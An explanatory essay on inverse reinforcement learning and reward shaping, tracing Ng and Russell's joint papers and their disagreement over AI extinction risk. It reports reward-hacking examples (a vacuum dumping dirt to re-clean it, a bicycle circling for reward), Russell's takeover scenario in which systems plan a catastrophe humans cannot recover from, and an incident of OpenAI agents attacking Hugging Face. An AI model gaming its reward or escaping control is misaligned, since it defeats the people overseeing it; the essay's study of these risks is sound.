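# Why two developers of inverse reinforcement learning disagree about AI risk: Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng

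## The method, the two researchers and the risk in dispute

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer someone's goal from a record of their behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, presented the first algorithms for it in a paper at a machine-learning conference. Both men became famous in the field, and they now disagree about whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity.

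In September 2026 Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of human extinction were "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). The same autumn, Russell gave the Indian broadcaster NDTV his view as a question: "How do you retain power forever over entities more powerful than human beings?" He found it extraordinarily difficult to come up with a positive answer.

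Russell and Ng worked together on inverse reinforcement learning, which concerns how a machine could learn what people want. It is therefore hard to attribute their disagreement about AI risk to one of them not understanding the technology, an accusation that people who disagree about AI risk often make against each other.

### Reinforcement learning and its inverse

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the actions that bring it the most reward over time. Making coffee can illustrate the terms. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as whether the beans are ground, the water is hot and the cup is full. An *action*, such as grinding or pouring, moves things from one state to another. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action, say 10 for drinking fresh coffee, 6 for drinking instant and 0 for each step of preparation. A *policy* is a rule that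 gives an action for every state, including those in which someone has already ground the beans.

CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes the process as a loop. At each time step the agent (whatever is acting, here the coffee drinker) takes an action, the state changes, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. A learning program repeats this loop many times and shifts towards the actions that have brought reward.

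Rewards that come later usually count for less. A *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. Suppose instant coffee has a reward of 6 and takes one step to make, while fresh coffee has a reward of 10 and takes three. With a discount factor of 0.9, instant coffee is worth 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 and fresh coffee is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, so the best policy is to make fresh coffee. A drinker with the same tastes but less patience might have a factor of 0.7. The values then become 4.2 and 3.43, and the best policy is to make instant coffee.

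In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward numbers and the machine searches for the policy. Russell's example, in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), was DQN, a Google DeepMind program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score. Its only goal was a higher score. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the behaviour and tries to infer which reward numbers would make it the best thing to do. Russell imagined a domestic robot that sees its owner get out of bed, put some brown round things through a noisy machine and then look happy. The robot should conclude that coffee is part of what the owner values in the morning.

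In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for Markov decision processes, models in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. The paper's abstract defines the task as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior" and names two uses. One is apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns to perform a task as well as a demonstrator. The other is scientific research into what reward a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is in effect maximising.

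That definition makes the large assumption that the observed behaviour is optimal. A person who reaches for the instant coffee because he is half asleep will mislead an observer who assumes every choice is the best one available. Even if the drinker always chooses the best option, his behaviour does not determine the reward values. If the observer already knows that instant coffee is worth 6 and that the discount factor is 0.9, any value for fresh coffee above about 7.4 is consistent with the same behaviour. So is a reward function that gives zero to everything, because then no policy is better than any other. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and much of their paper deals with ways to choose among the reward functions that fit.

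Others had inferred goals from behavior before Ng and Russell. Control theorists had studied the problem since the 1960s as inverse optimal control, a name that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an encyclopedia entry by Abbeel and Ng (2017), lists as a synonym. Economists had long inferred people's preferences from their choices. Russell (1998) had also raised the problem for machine learning in a three-page paper he wrote alone, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell "developed" inverse reinforcement learning in the sense that they turned an existing problem into machine-learning algorithms.

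### Russell and Ng

Stuart Russell was born in Portsmouth, England, in 1962, studied physics at Oxford and earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford. He is a professor at Berkeley and co-wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. More than 1,500 universities in 135 countries teach from it, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. His early research began from the problem that a perfectly rational agent would have to optimise over the entire future, which no computer can do. He told Quanta Magazine that the textbook's first edition, published in 1994, already had a section called "What if we do succeed?", because people in AI did not seem to be thinking about it much. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, and in 2019 he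 published *Human Compatible*, a book on how to keep advanced AI under human control.

Russell asked in print what success in AI would mean four years before his first paper on inverse reinforcement learning, so his work on the method did not start his worry about AI.

Andrew Ng was born in London in 1976. He studied at Carnegie Mellon and MIT, earned his doctorate at Berkeley, and then taught at Stanford. His old Stanford web page lists reinforcement learning and robotic control among his interests, and Pieter Abbeel, his co-author on the encyclopedia entry, among his doctoral students. Ng later helped start Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and the online course company Coursera. He also led AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu and founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI online. Constantin notes that Ng worked with Dario Amodei and Sam Altman earlier in their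 careers. Amodei now runs Anthropic and Altman runs OpenAI, two of the companies whose staff have issued the warnings Ng rejects.

Michael I. Jordan, another Berkeley professor and a leading figure in machine learning, supervised Ng's doctorate, although people often call Ng Russell's student. Neurotree's *Andrew Y. Ng*, an entry in an online genealogy of academics, lists Jordan as the supervisor of the 2003 doctorate and does not mention Russell. Neurotree's users supply its entries, so that page alone would be weak evidence, but the usual biographies of Ng and Jordan agree with it.

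Russell was still a close collaborator. Ng was a graduate student in a department where Russell was a professor, and the two wrote about reward functions together. Ng's thesis, *Shaping and Policy Search in Reinforcement Learning*, deals partly with shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards so that a system learns faster. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) is also about shaping, and was presented a year before the paper on inverse reinforcement learning. This collaboration does not make Ng a student who later rejected his teacher's views on risk.

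### What they disagree about

*Superintelligence* means an AI system that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The loss of control matters to Russell's case because he thinks disaster could be gradual. He told NDTV that people might gradually let machines run companies, governments and universities, and lose the skills needed to take back control. He also described a fast version, in which machines come to see people as a threat and destroy them.

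Neither of Russell's accounts of the risk requires a machine that hates anyone. In February 2026, he spoke of AI systems taking control, with human civilisation as "collateral damage" (*AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, The Straits Times). The argument he found most convincing in 2015 was that someone might build a system that is extremely good at maximising a slightly wrong function. He illustrated it with an example from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into a junkyard of them.

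Ng disputes the claim about extinction but accepts that AI carries risks. In the Bloomberg interview, which NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* carried, he cited AI's cybersecurity capabilities as one source of risk and said that the industry had "practical engineering problems" to work on.

People who argue over that claim tend to mix three questions: whether it is hard to tell a machine what people want, whether systems far more capable than today's will arrive soon, and whether ordinary engineering will catch the faults in time. The answers are largely independent, and Russell and Ng disagree much more on some questions than on others.

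Russell and Ng largely agree that objectives are hard to specify. Abbeel and Ng give this difficulty as a reason for inverse reinforcement learning. Their example is driving, where a good driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane, how often to change lanes and distance from the kerb. Anyone who writes a reward function for driving has to put a number on each trade-off, and engineers often spend a great deal of effort adjusting the numbers until the system behaves as they intended. *Reward misspecification* occurs when a written or learned reward function differs from what its designers want. In an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, for ever.

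The agreement is limited because Abbeel and Ng describe a nuisance that an engineer can fix during development. An engineer who sees the system drive badly changes the numbers and runs it again. Russell is concerned with a case where nobody would have the chance to correct the system and rerun it.

Which of those cases applies depends on how capable the system is. In New Delhi in February 2026, Russell attributed the problem to "a combination of misalignment and competence" (Mint, *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit*, 2026). Misalignment here means that a system's objectives differ from those of the people it affects. A weak system with a bad objective does limited harm, as Russell has said himself. He described a household robot that finds no food in the fridge and cooks the family cat. He told Quanta Magazine that after one or two such incidents, people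 would stop buying the robots, so manufacturers have a strong commercial reason to get the values right.

Whether such limits will hold depends on how AI develops and how soon. In 2015 Russell said two or three pieces were still missing, including the ability to plan in large abstract steps such as "book a flight" instead of individual movements. Once those were solved, he saw no clear major obstacle to human-level AI. The same year, Ng compared worrying about hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, an argument that the danger is far off. He has since used other arguments as well. NDTV Profit (2026) reported that at a conference in New Delhi in October 2026, he called it "ridiculous" for a company to say that it could wipe out humanity, because "technology just doesn't work that way". This argument is about the nature of technology and doesn't depend on when superintelligence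 might arrive.

Both men compare AI to aeroplanes when discussing whether engineers can correct its faults in time. Ng argues that nobody controls an aeroplane perfectly, but engineers repeatedly found and fixed problems until they could control aeroplanes pretty well, and that AI is now in the middle of the same process. Russell said in his September interview with NDTV that a manufacturer may not sell an aeroplane and put passengers in it until it meets the safety requirements. He wants AI systems to face the same barrier before release.

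Both descriptions of aviation are correct. Regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, and investigators learn from the crashes that happen anyway. But the rest of the world can learn from a plane crash, and Russell doubts that it could learn from the worst AI failure. He argues that AI systems have no incentive to cause a catastrophe that would lead governments to shut the industry down, and that if they planned a catastrophe, they would choose one that left people unable to regain control.

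That reasoning depends heavily on the system being capable enough to plan far ahead and foresee how governments would respond. Ng's comparison depends on dangerous faults appearing first in failures small enough to survive. He treats the attack by OpenAI's agents on the code-hosting platform Hugging Face as one such failure, and describes it as a set of engineering problems that OpenAI and others now take much more seriously. Russell cites the same attack as an example of a company losing control of its systems. People noticed the incident and could investigate it, which fits Ng's account of repeated failure and repair, but it doesn't show whether repairs made to today's agents would still hold for a system capable of the catastrophe Russell describes.

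## The papers Ng and Russell wrote together, 1999 and 2000

In his 1998 paper, Russell argued that researchers who study people and animals should treat the reward function as an unknown and work it out from behaviour. A bee, for example, may be trading nectar against distance, time and the risk of meeting a predator, and a biologist watching it cannot know beforehand how much each of these counts. Russell and Ng kept this motive in their joint paper two years later. According to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), its introduction mentions bee foraging and birdsong.

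Russell's other reason was apprenticeship learning, in which learning the demonstrator's reward function could be a useful step. The alternative is to copy the demonstrator's actions, but Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University, said that a machine trained this way sees only the situations the demonstrator happened to meet, and that what it learns may stop working when the machine or its surroundings change. A robot with longer legs than its teacher can't reuse the teacher's exact movements, but it can pursue the same goal. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Russell's paper when they explain why a reward function carries over from one agent to another. They also note that a complete policy is rarely available to copy. Traffic datasets, for example, hold the paths that cars took, but not what each driver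 would have done in every other situation.

Demonstrating a task can also be easier than specifying it. Parr asked his students, "What are you optimizing when you ride a bicycle?" Two researchers had to answer that question in code the same year Russell's paper appeared, and their first answer did not work as intended.

### Extra rewards and the circling bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A program that starts by acting more or less at random will seldom reach a distant goal, so it learns very little from a reward given only at the end. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a reward for driving towards the goal, but no penalty for driving away from it. The program learned to ride in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around its starting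 point. It earned reward on the part of each circle where the bicycle headed towards the goal and lost none on the part where the bicycle headed away.

This was one of the cases that motivated the 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues on reward shaping. In the paper's similar football example, a designer rewarded a player program for touching the ball, because possession matters in the game, and the program learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

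In a 2016 lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues, Toryn Klassen reduced the bicycle problem to a line of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move has a reward of −1, except the last move into the goal, which has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. The best policy is to go straight to the goal. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move to the right, a move right has a reward of 2 and a move left still has a reward of −1, so going right and then left again gives a net reward of 1. The bicycle can repeat this until its total reward exceeds anything it could get by finishing, so it never finishes.

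A small change in the bonus, which a designer could easily overlook, can stop the bicycle from reaching the goal. Without the bonus, going right and back again gives a total reward of −2. A bonus of 1.9 brings the total for each round trip to −0.1, and the bicycle still heads for the goal. A bonus of 2.1 brings it to 0.1, and the bicycle goes back and forth forever.

Ng and colleagues found a form of hint that never causes this. The designer first chooses a *potential*, written Φ, which assigns a number to every state. The number can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. The extra reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is then

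F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is simply the rise or fall in potential. Height on a hillside works the same way, since a walker who comes back to her starting point has gone down exactly as far as she has gone up. Klassen gave his four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move right still earns a bonus of 3, but a move left now brings a penalty of 3, and a round trip costs 2, just as it did before anyone added hints.

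This leaves the best policy unchanged because most of the extra reward terms cancel. Suppose the system passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first extra reward is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted by one step, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). Adding the two cancels γΦ(s₁), adding the next cancels γ²Φ(s₂), and so on along the whole path. Over an endless run with discounting, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the system started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the policies stay in the same order.

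The formal proof uses the value of an action, which is the total discounted reward from taking that action now and acting in the best way afterwards. The Bellman equation relates this value to the immediate reward and the value of the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for the problem with hints, so the value of action a in state s with hints is its original value minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action stays the same. The same relation holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly the best for the problem with hints is also nearly the best for the original problem. This is useful because a learning program often stops short of the exact optimum.

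A designer can safely multiply all the rewards by the same positive number, as in ordinary utility theory, and add rewards of the potential form. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change can make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The bonus of 1.9 was harmless only because each move happened to carry a penalty of 1.

Ng and colleagues tested whether such hints help on square grids, with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. Each step carried a penalty of 1. The program moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. A program heading for the goal should therefore get about 0.8 squares closer per step, so they set the potential to minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8. On a 10 × 10 grid, the start is 18 squares from the goal, so the potential there is −22.5, based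 on an estimate that the journey will take 22.5 steps. Programs with this hint learned faster than programs without it, and so did programs with a potential half that size. In a harder version, the program had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential depended on how many it had collected.

The ideal potential is the true value of each state, because then every state in the new problem has a value of zero and there is almost nothing left to learn. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the problem, so in practice the designer estimates them. A bad estimate can slow learning, but the theorem guarantees that it can't change which policy is best.

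The abstract calls the earlier failures "bugs" in reward shaping procedures, and the paper explains where they come from and gives designers a rule that prevents them. This fits Ng's later view of AI's faults as engineering problems. However, the guarantee covers only the hints. It assumes that the original reward function is correct and preserves whatever policy is best for it. For example, the textbook's robot vacuum cleaner would still learn to dump out its dirt, and a well-designed potential would only help it learn this sooner.

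### The rewards that fit a given behaviour

The shaping theorem limits what can be inferred about rewards from behaviour. Adding a potential-based reward never changes the best policy, so an observer who sees only the best policy can't tell whether such a reward is there. Every choice of Φ produces another reward function that fits the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) builds on the 1999 theorem and works out the full set of changes to a reward function that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

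*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* directly studies the set of rewards that fit an agent's behavior. Ng and Russell began with the easiest case, where there are finitely many states and the observer knows the agent's whole policy and the probability of every move from one state to another. They labelled the actions so that the agent takes action 1 in every state. The result is just as general, because the labels are arbitrary and can differ from state to state.

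Let r be the list of rewards, one for each state, and V the list of values, meaning the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action 1, and Pₐ the same table for some other action a. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V = r + γP₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹r

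Here I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1 in matrix algebra. The agent's policy is optimal if, in every state, action 1 leads on average to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. The reward of the present state doesn't enter the comparison, since the agent gets it whichever action it takes. It is enough to check a single departure from the policy at a time, because if no single change of action helps, no combination of changes does either. The condition is therefore P₁V ≥ PₐV for every other action a, and putting in the expression for V gives

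(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹r ≥ 0

This is the paper's main theorem. The observer knows everything in it except r, and each line is a linear inequality, so the theorem describes exactly which rewards fit the observed behavior. Researchers now call these rewards the feasible reward set, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026).

If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds, whatever the agent does. Discarding that one solution doesn't help much. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that if some reward function makes the observed policy strictly better than the alternatives, then infinitely many do, even if multiples of the same reward function count as one.

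The smallest possible example has two states, L and R, and two actions. Action 1 always leads to R and action 2 always leads to L. An observer sees the agent take action 1 every time. An agent that starts in R collects R's reward for ever. An agent that starts in L collects L's reward once and then R's reward for ever. The two differ only in the first step, so R is the more valuable state exactly when its own reward is higher, and the matrix condition reduces to

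reward(R) ≥ reward(L)

The pair (0, 1), with the reward of L written first, satisfies this. With a discount factor of 0.9, R is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and L is worth 9. The pair (−5, −4) also satisfies it, with R worth −40 and L worth −41, and so does (0, 0). All three pairs fit an agent that always goes to R, so the observer can never find out which is right, however long he watches.

In this two-state world the ambiguity is harmless, because a machine that maximises either (0, 1) or (−5, −4) will do what the agent did. The ambiguity matters once there is a third state, where the reward is always 0, and an action that leads to it. A machine in R with the rewards (0, 1) gets a total of 10 by staying and 1 by leaving, so it stays. With the rewards (−5, −4), it gets −40 by staying and −4 by leaving, so it leaves at once.

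This weakens one of the main arguments for inferring rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". That may be true of the agent's real reward function, but one that merely fits the agent's past behaviour may not transfer at all, and the observer cannot tell which kind he has found.

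More data of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity. In a numerical test in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), the learning program was given complete information about the optimal policy and how the environment worked. It found a reward function whose best policy was close to the true one, but the rewards were wrong. Different data can help, since an observer who saw the agent turn down the exit would know that (−5, −4) was wrong. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* also cites studies in which combining behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity. But the observer can learn this way only from choices the agent has faced.

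### Choosing among the rewards

Ng and Russell still needed an algorithm that returned one reward function, so they added their own criteria for a good one. They looked for a reward function that made the observed policy better than the alternatives by as much as possible. For each state, they calculated the difference between the value of the agent's action and the value of the next best action, then added up these differences. The all-zero reward function scores zero on this measure because it gives every action the same value.

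Maximising the gaps alone has no finite answer, since doubling all the rewards doubles all the gaps. Ng and Russell therefore limited the size of each reward. They also subtracted a penalty equal to a constant λ times the sum of the sizes of all the rewards. This kind of penalty tends to make many rewards exactly zero, so the answer is simpler, with nonzero rewards in only a few states. The gaps, the limit, the penalty and the optimality condition can all be written in linear form, so the task is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly even when it is large.

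In the two-state world, the gap is reward(R) − reward(L) in both states, so the programme maximises twice that difference, minus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the two rewards. If the ceiling is 1 and λ is below 2, the answer is (−1, 1). If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the gaps and the answer is (0, 0). (−1, 1) satisfies the condition and explains the behaviour, but the behaviour doesn't single it out. It results from favouring a wide gap and from the ceiling, both of which Ng and Russell chose. They were open about this and called their criteria "natural heuristics".

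Their second algorithm is for problems with too many states to list, or infinitely many, such as the position and speed of a car. Here the observer describes each state by a few features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

reward(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

For a car, φ₁ might be its speed and φ₂ its distance from the kerb. The algorithm only has to find the weights, the α's. It can't check the optimality condition in infinitely many states, so it checks a sample of them. The true reward may also depend on something the features leave out, in which case there may be no weights that make the observed policy exactly optimal, so the algorithm penalises violations of the condition instead of forbidding them. This makes it usable on harder problems, but the reward it infers can depend only on the features a person picked in advance.

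The third algorithm drops the assumption that the observer knows the whole policy. He has only recordings of the agent at work, which is the usual situation with people. The algorithm starts with a random policy and then repeats a cycle:

1. It estimates how well the agent and each policy found so far would score on each feature, by averaging over many runs.
2. It solves a linear programme for the weights that put the agent furthest ahead of those policies.
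3. It uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list of rivals.

Each new policy is the best one under the current guess about the reward, so the next guess has to explain why the agent behaved differently. The drawback is that every round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. Parr judged this version "not very practical/efficient" but still an important first step. Abbeel and Ng built on the idea in their 2004 work on apprenticeship learning.

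Ng and Russell tried the algorithms on three small problems. One was a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in only one corner square, where each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. The Gradient reports that the estimated reward function became simpler as they raised the penalty λ. Another problem was mountain car, a standard test in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The true reward was −1 for every step until the car reached the top.

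For the last problem, a continuous version of the grid, Ng and Russell used the algorithm that works from recordings. The agent moved around a square with sides of length 1, in steps of 0.2 with some random error. The true reward was 1 in a corner patch measuring 0.2 by 0.2 and 0 everywhere else. The algorithm estimated the reward using smooth, bell-shaped features, which can't exactly reproduce a patch with sharp edges, but it still produced reasonable solutions.

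These results are encouraging for a first paper, but the tests suited the method. In both grid problems the true reward was zero almost everywhere, and the penalty favours reward functions of that kind. Ng and Russell had also written the true reward themselves, so they could compare each estimate with it. Someone observing a bee or a person can't make that comparison, and has to assume that the real reward is simple and that the observed behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives.

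Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for further research, and Russell's later work examines what a machine can learn from people who make mistakes. A recent survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), still treats the ambiguity of rewards as central to inferring objectives from decisions, and traces one of its own formulations back to Ng and Russell's inequalities.

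By the summer of 2000, both men had co-authored proofs that a sensible-looking addition to a reward function can ruin a system's behaviour, and that even a perfect record of behaviour doesn't determine the reward. Neither could easily have said afterwards that telling a machine what people want is simple, and neither has. The abstracts of the two joint papers don't mention any danger from advanced AI. Russell was already asking elsewhere what would happen if AI succeeded, but the theorems don't help to answer that. They apply equally to a bicycle on a line of four positions and to a system far more capable than any person, and they don't address how much damage a wrong reward would do or whether anyone could correct it.

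## Ng's use of the method: learning to drive and fly from demonstrations

Ng and Russell had tried to find the reward function behind a demonstrator's behaviour, and had shown that many reward functions fit it. At Stanford, Ng and his student Pieter Abbeel used inverse reinforcement learning for a more practical aim. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), they wanted only a machine that performs as well as the demonstrator.

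Their main example was highway driving, and they did not believe they could write a good reward function for it. In a footnote they conceded that the true reward may be easy to state in English, since it might just be the driver's "personal happiness". But it is hard to express happiness as a function of where the cars are.

### Feature expectations

Like Ng and Russell's algorithm for large problems, the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that a person has chosen. Each feature is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the car's situation, such as whether it is in the right lane or has just hit another car. The weights are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1.

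Because the reward is a sum, the total reward for a whole drive splits up in the same way. For each feature, an observer can add up its discounted values along a drive and average the totals over many drives. Abbeel and Ng called these averages *feature expectations*, written μ. The value of a policy π is then

value(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + … + w_kμ_k(π)

With a discount factor of 0.9, a driver who spends the first time step in the middle lane and every later one in the right lane has a feature expectation of 1 for the middle lane and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for the right lane. If she gives the middle lane a weight of 0.1 and the right lane 0.3, the value of her drive is (0.1 × 1) + (0.3 × 9) = 2.8. An observer who doesn't know her weights can still measure both feature expectations.

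Suppose a machine spends the first two steps in the middle lane, so its feature expectations are 1.9 and 8.1. By her weights, its drive is worth 0.19 + 2.43 = 2.62, which is 0.18 less than hers. The observer can't calculate that difference without knowing her weights, but he knows it can't exceed 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because the two drives differ by 0.9 on each feature and no weight is larger than 1.

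The general argument is the same. The difference in value is the sum of each weight times the gap on that feature. If every weight is at most 1 in size and the gaps add up to at most ε, the difference in value is at most ε. Lecture slides from McGill University give the result in this form. Abbeel and Ng measured the gap as the straight-line distance between the two lists of feature expectations:

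|w·μ(machine) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(machine) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ 1 × ε

Here ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is at most 1 if the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The right-hand side no longer contains the unknown weights, so a machine that matches the expert's feature expectations also matches her performance, without anyone having to find out what she wants.

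### The loop and its stopping rule

Abbeel and Ng searched for such a machine with nearly the same cycle as Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded behaviour. Each round finds the weights, of length at most 1, for which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then trains the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list of policies. Abbeel and Ng added a rule that stops the loop once the widest margin is ε or less, and they proved that the margin eventually gets that small.

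One can picture each policy as a point in a space with one axis per feature. Choosing the weights means finding the direction in which the expert's point lies furthest beyond the others. The new policy goes as far as possible in that direction, which closes part of the gap. The proven limit on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states. This matters for driving because a few features can describe an enormous number of traffic situations.

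When the loop stops, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert's performance. Which one depends on the unknown weights, so Abbeel and Ng suggested that a person examine the policies and choose. Alternatively, the machine can pick a policy at random before each drive, with probabilities that bring the averages close to the expert's. If the expert spends half of every trip in the left lane and half in the right, the machine could match her averages by driving half its trips entirely in the left lane and the other half entirely in the right. Its total reward would equal hers under any weights on those two features, even though none of its trips would look like hers.

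The method also relaxes an assumption of the 2000 paper by requiring only that the expert try to maximise the reward, not that she succeed. The guarantee is relative to how well she does, so a machine trained on a mediocre driver may be mediocre too.

### Grid worlds and five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on grids of 128 × 128 squares, divided into 64 regions. About one region in ten had a reward, and each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. They compared the algorithm with three simpler programs that copied the expert. One repeated the expert's action in any square the expert had visited in the demonstrations, and moved at random everywhere else. The new algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while this program needed far more. The other two programs learned one way of choosing moves for each region and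 never reached the expert's level.

The method needed far fewer demonstrations in these experiments than its theoretical guarantee assumes. By Abbeel and Ng's formula, about 100,000 demonstrations are enough with 64 features to be 95% confident that the error is at most a tenth of the largest possible return.

The second test was a driving simulator. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and couldn't slow down. It could only choose among three lanes and the verges on either side. Five features recorded its position across the road, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and the researchers picked a policy by inspection afterwards.

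| Driving style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right verge, returning to the road to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
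| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

Judged by eye, the learned policies reproduced all five driving styles. Abbeel and Ng couldn't score them against a true reward, because nobody had written one. The algorithm learned to hit cars as readily as to avoid them, because its only standard of good driving was the demonstration.

Most of the weights make sense, but some don't correspond to anything the driver wanted. The middle-lane driver was ignoring other cars, yet the learned weight for collisions is slightly positive. The driver who tried to hit cars never left the road on either side, yet the learned weight is −0.110 for the left verge and −0.006 for the right. That difference comes from the algorithm rather than the demonstration. The algorithm sets weights by comparing the driver with its own trial policies, which must have strayed onto the left verge more often.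 Abbeel and Ng warned that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

### The missing pedestrian

The paper lists staying far from pedestrians among the things drivers care about, but none of the simulator's 15 features covers pedestrians. Suppose someone adds a sixteenth feature, equal to 1 whenever the car hits a pedestrian. The simulated highway has no pedestrians, so the feature expectation is zero for the driver and for every policy the algorithm tries, and the feature adds nothing to their expected reward whatever its weight. The algorithm therefore can't learn from the two minutes of driving data how much the driver cares about not hitting people.

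The algorithm will set the weight on pedestrians to exactly zero, because the weight vector's length can't exceed 1 and using any of that length on pedestrians wouldn't widen the margin. This is harmless on the highway, and the guarantee holds whatever the driver thinks about pedestrians.

The weights the car learned from the careful driver in the first row of the table were 0.0318 for the right lane and 0.0078 for the middle lane. Suppose the car is driving with these weights in the right lane of a town street, and someone steps in front of it. Moving to the middle lane would reduce its reward by 0.024 for each time step it stays there, while hitting the person would not reduce its reward at all. If the middle lane is no better in other respects, the best policy under the learned reward is to stay in the right lane and hit the person, even though the driver who gave the demonstration would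 have swerved.

Copying her actions directly wouldn't help, because the recording contains no action for this situation. The algorithm could learn from a recording that included the situation, even without an accident. The careful driver never hit another car, yet the algorithm still gave collisions a negative weight, because its trial policies hit cars in the simulator and she didn't. A few minutes of careful driving in a simulated town could teach it about pedestrians in the same way, but somebody would first have to think of pedestrians and add them to both the simulator and the list of features.

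A machine can copy an expert in familiar conditions without knowing what the expert wants, but to act well in new conditions, it has to know at least the expert's preferences that matter there.

### Teaching a helicopter to fly

Ng began working on helicopters before he worked with Abbeel. In Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*, he recalled that during his doctorate he asked people what the hardest problems in robotics were, and some friends suggested flying helicopters. In *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Kim and colleagues fitted a model of how a helicopter moves and used it to train a controller, the program that works the controls. The helicopter hovered in place and flew several manoeuvres from a competition for radio-controlled helicopters. A Stanford University list of flights dates the team's first upside-down hover to December 2003 and its first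 flips and rolls to November 2006.

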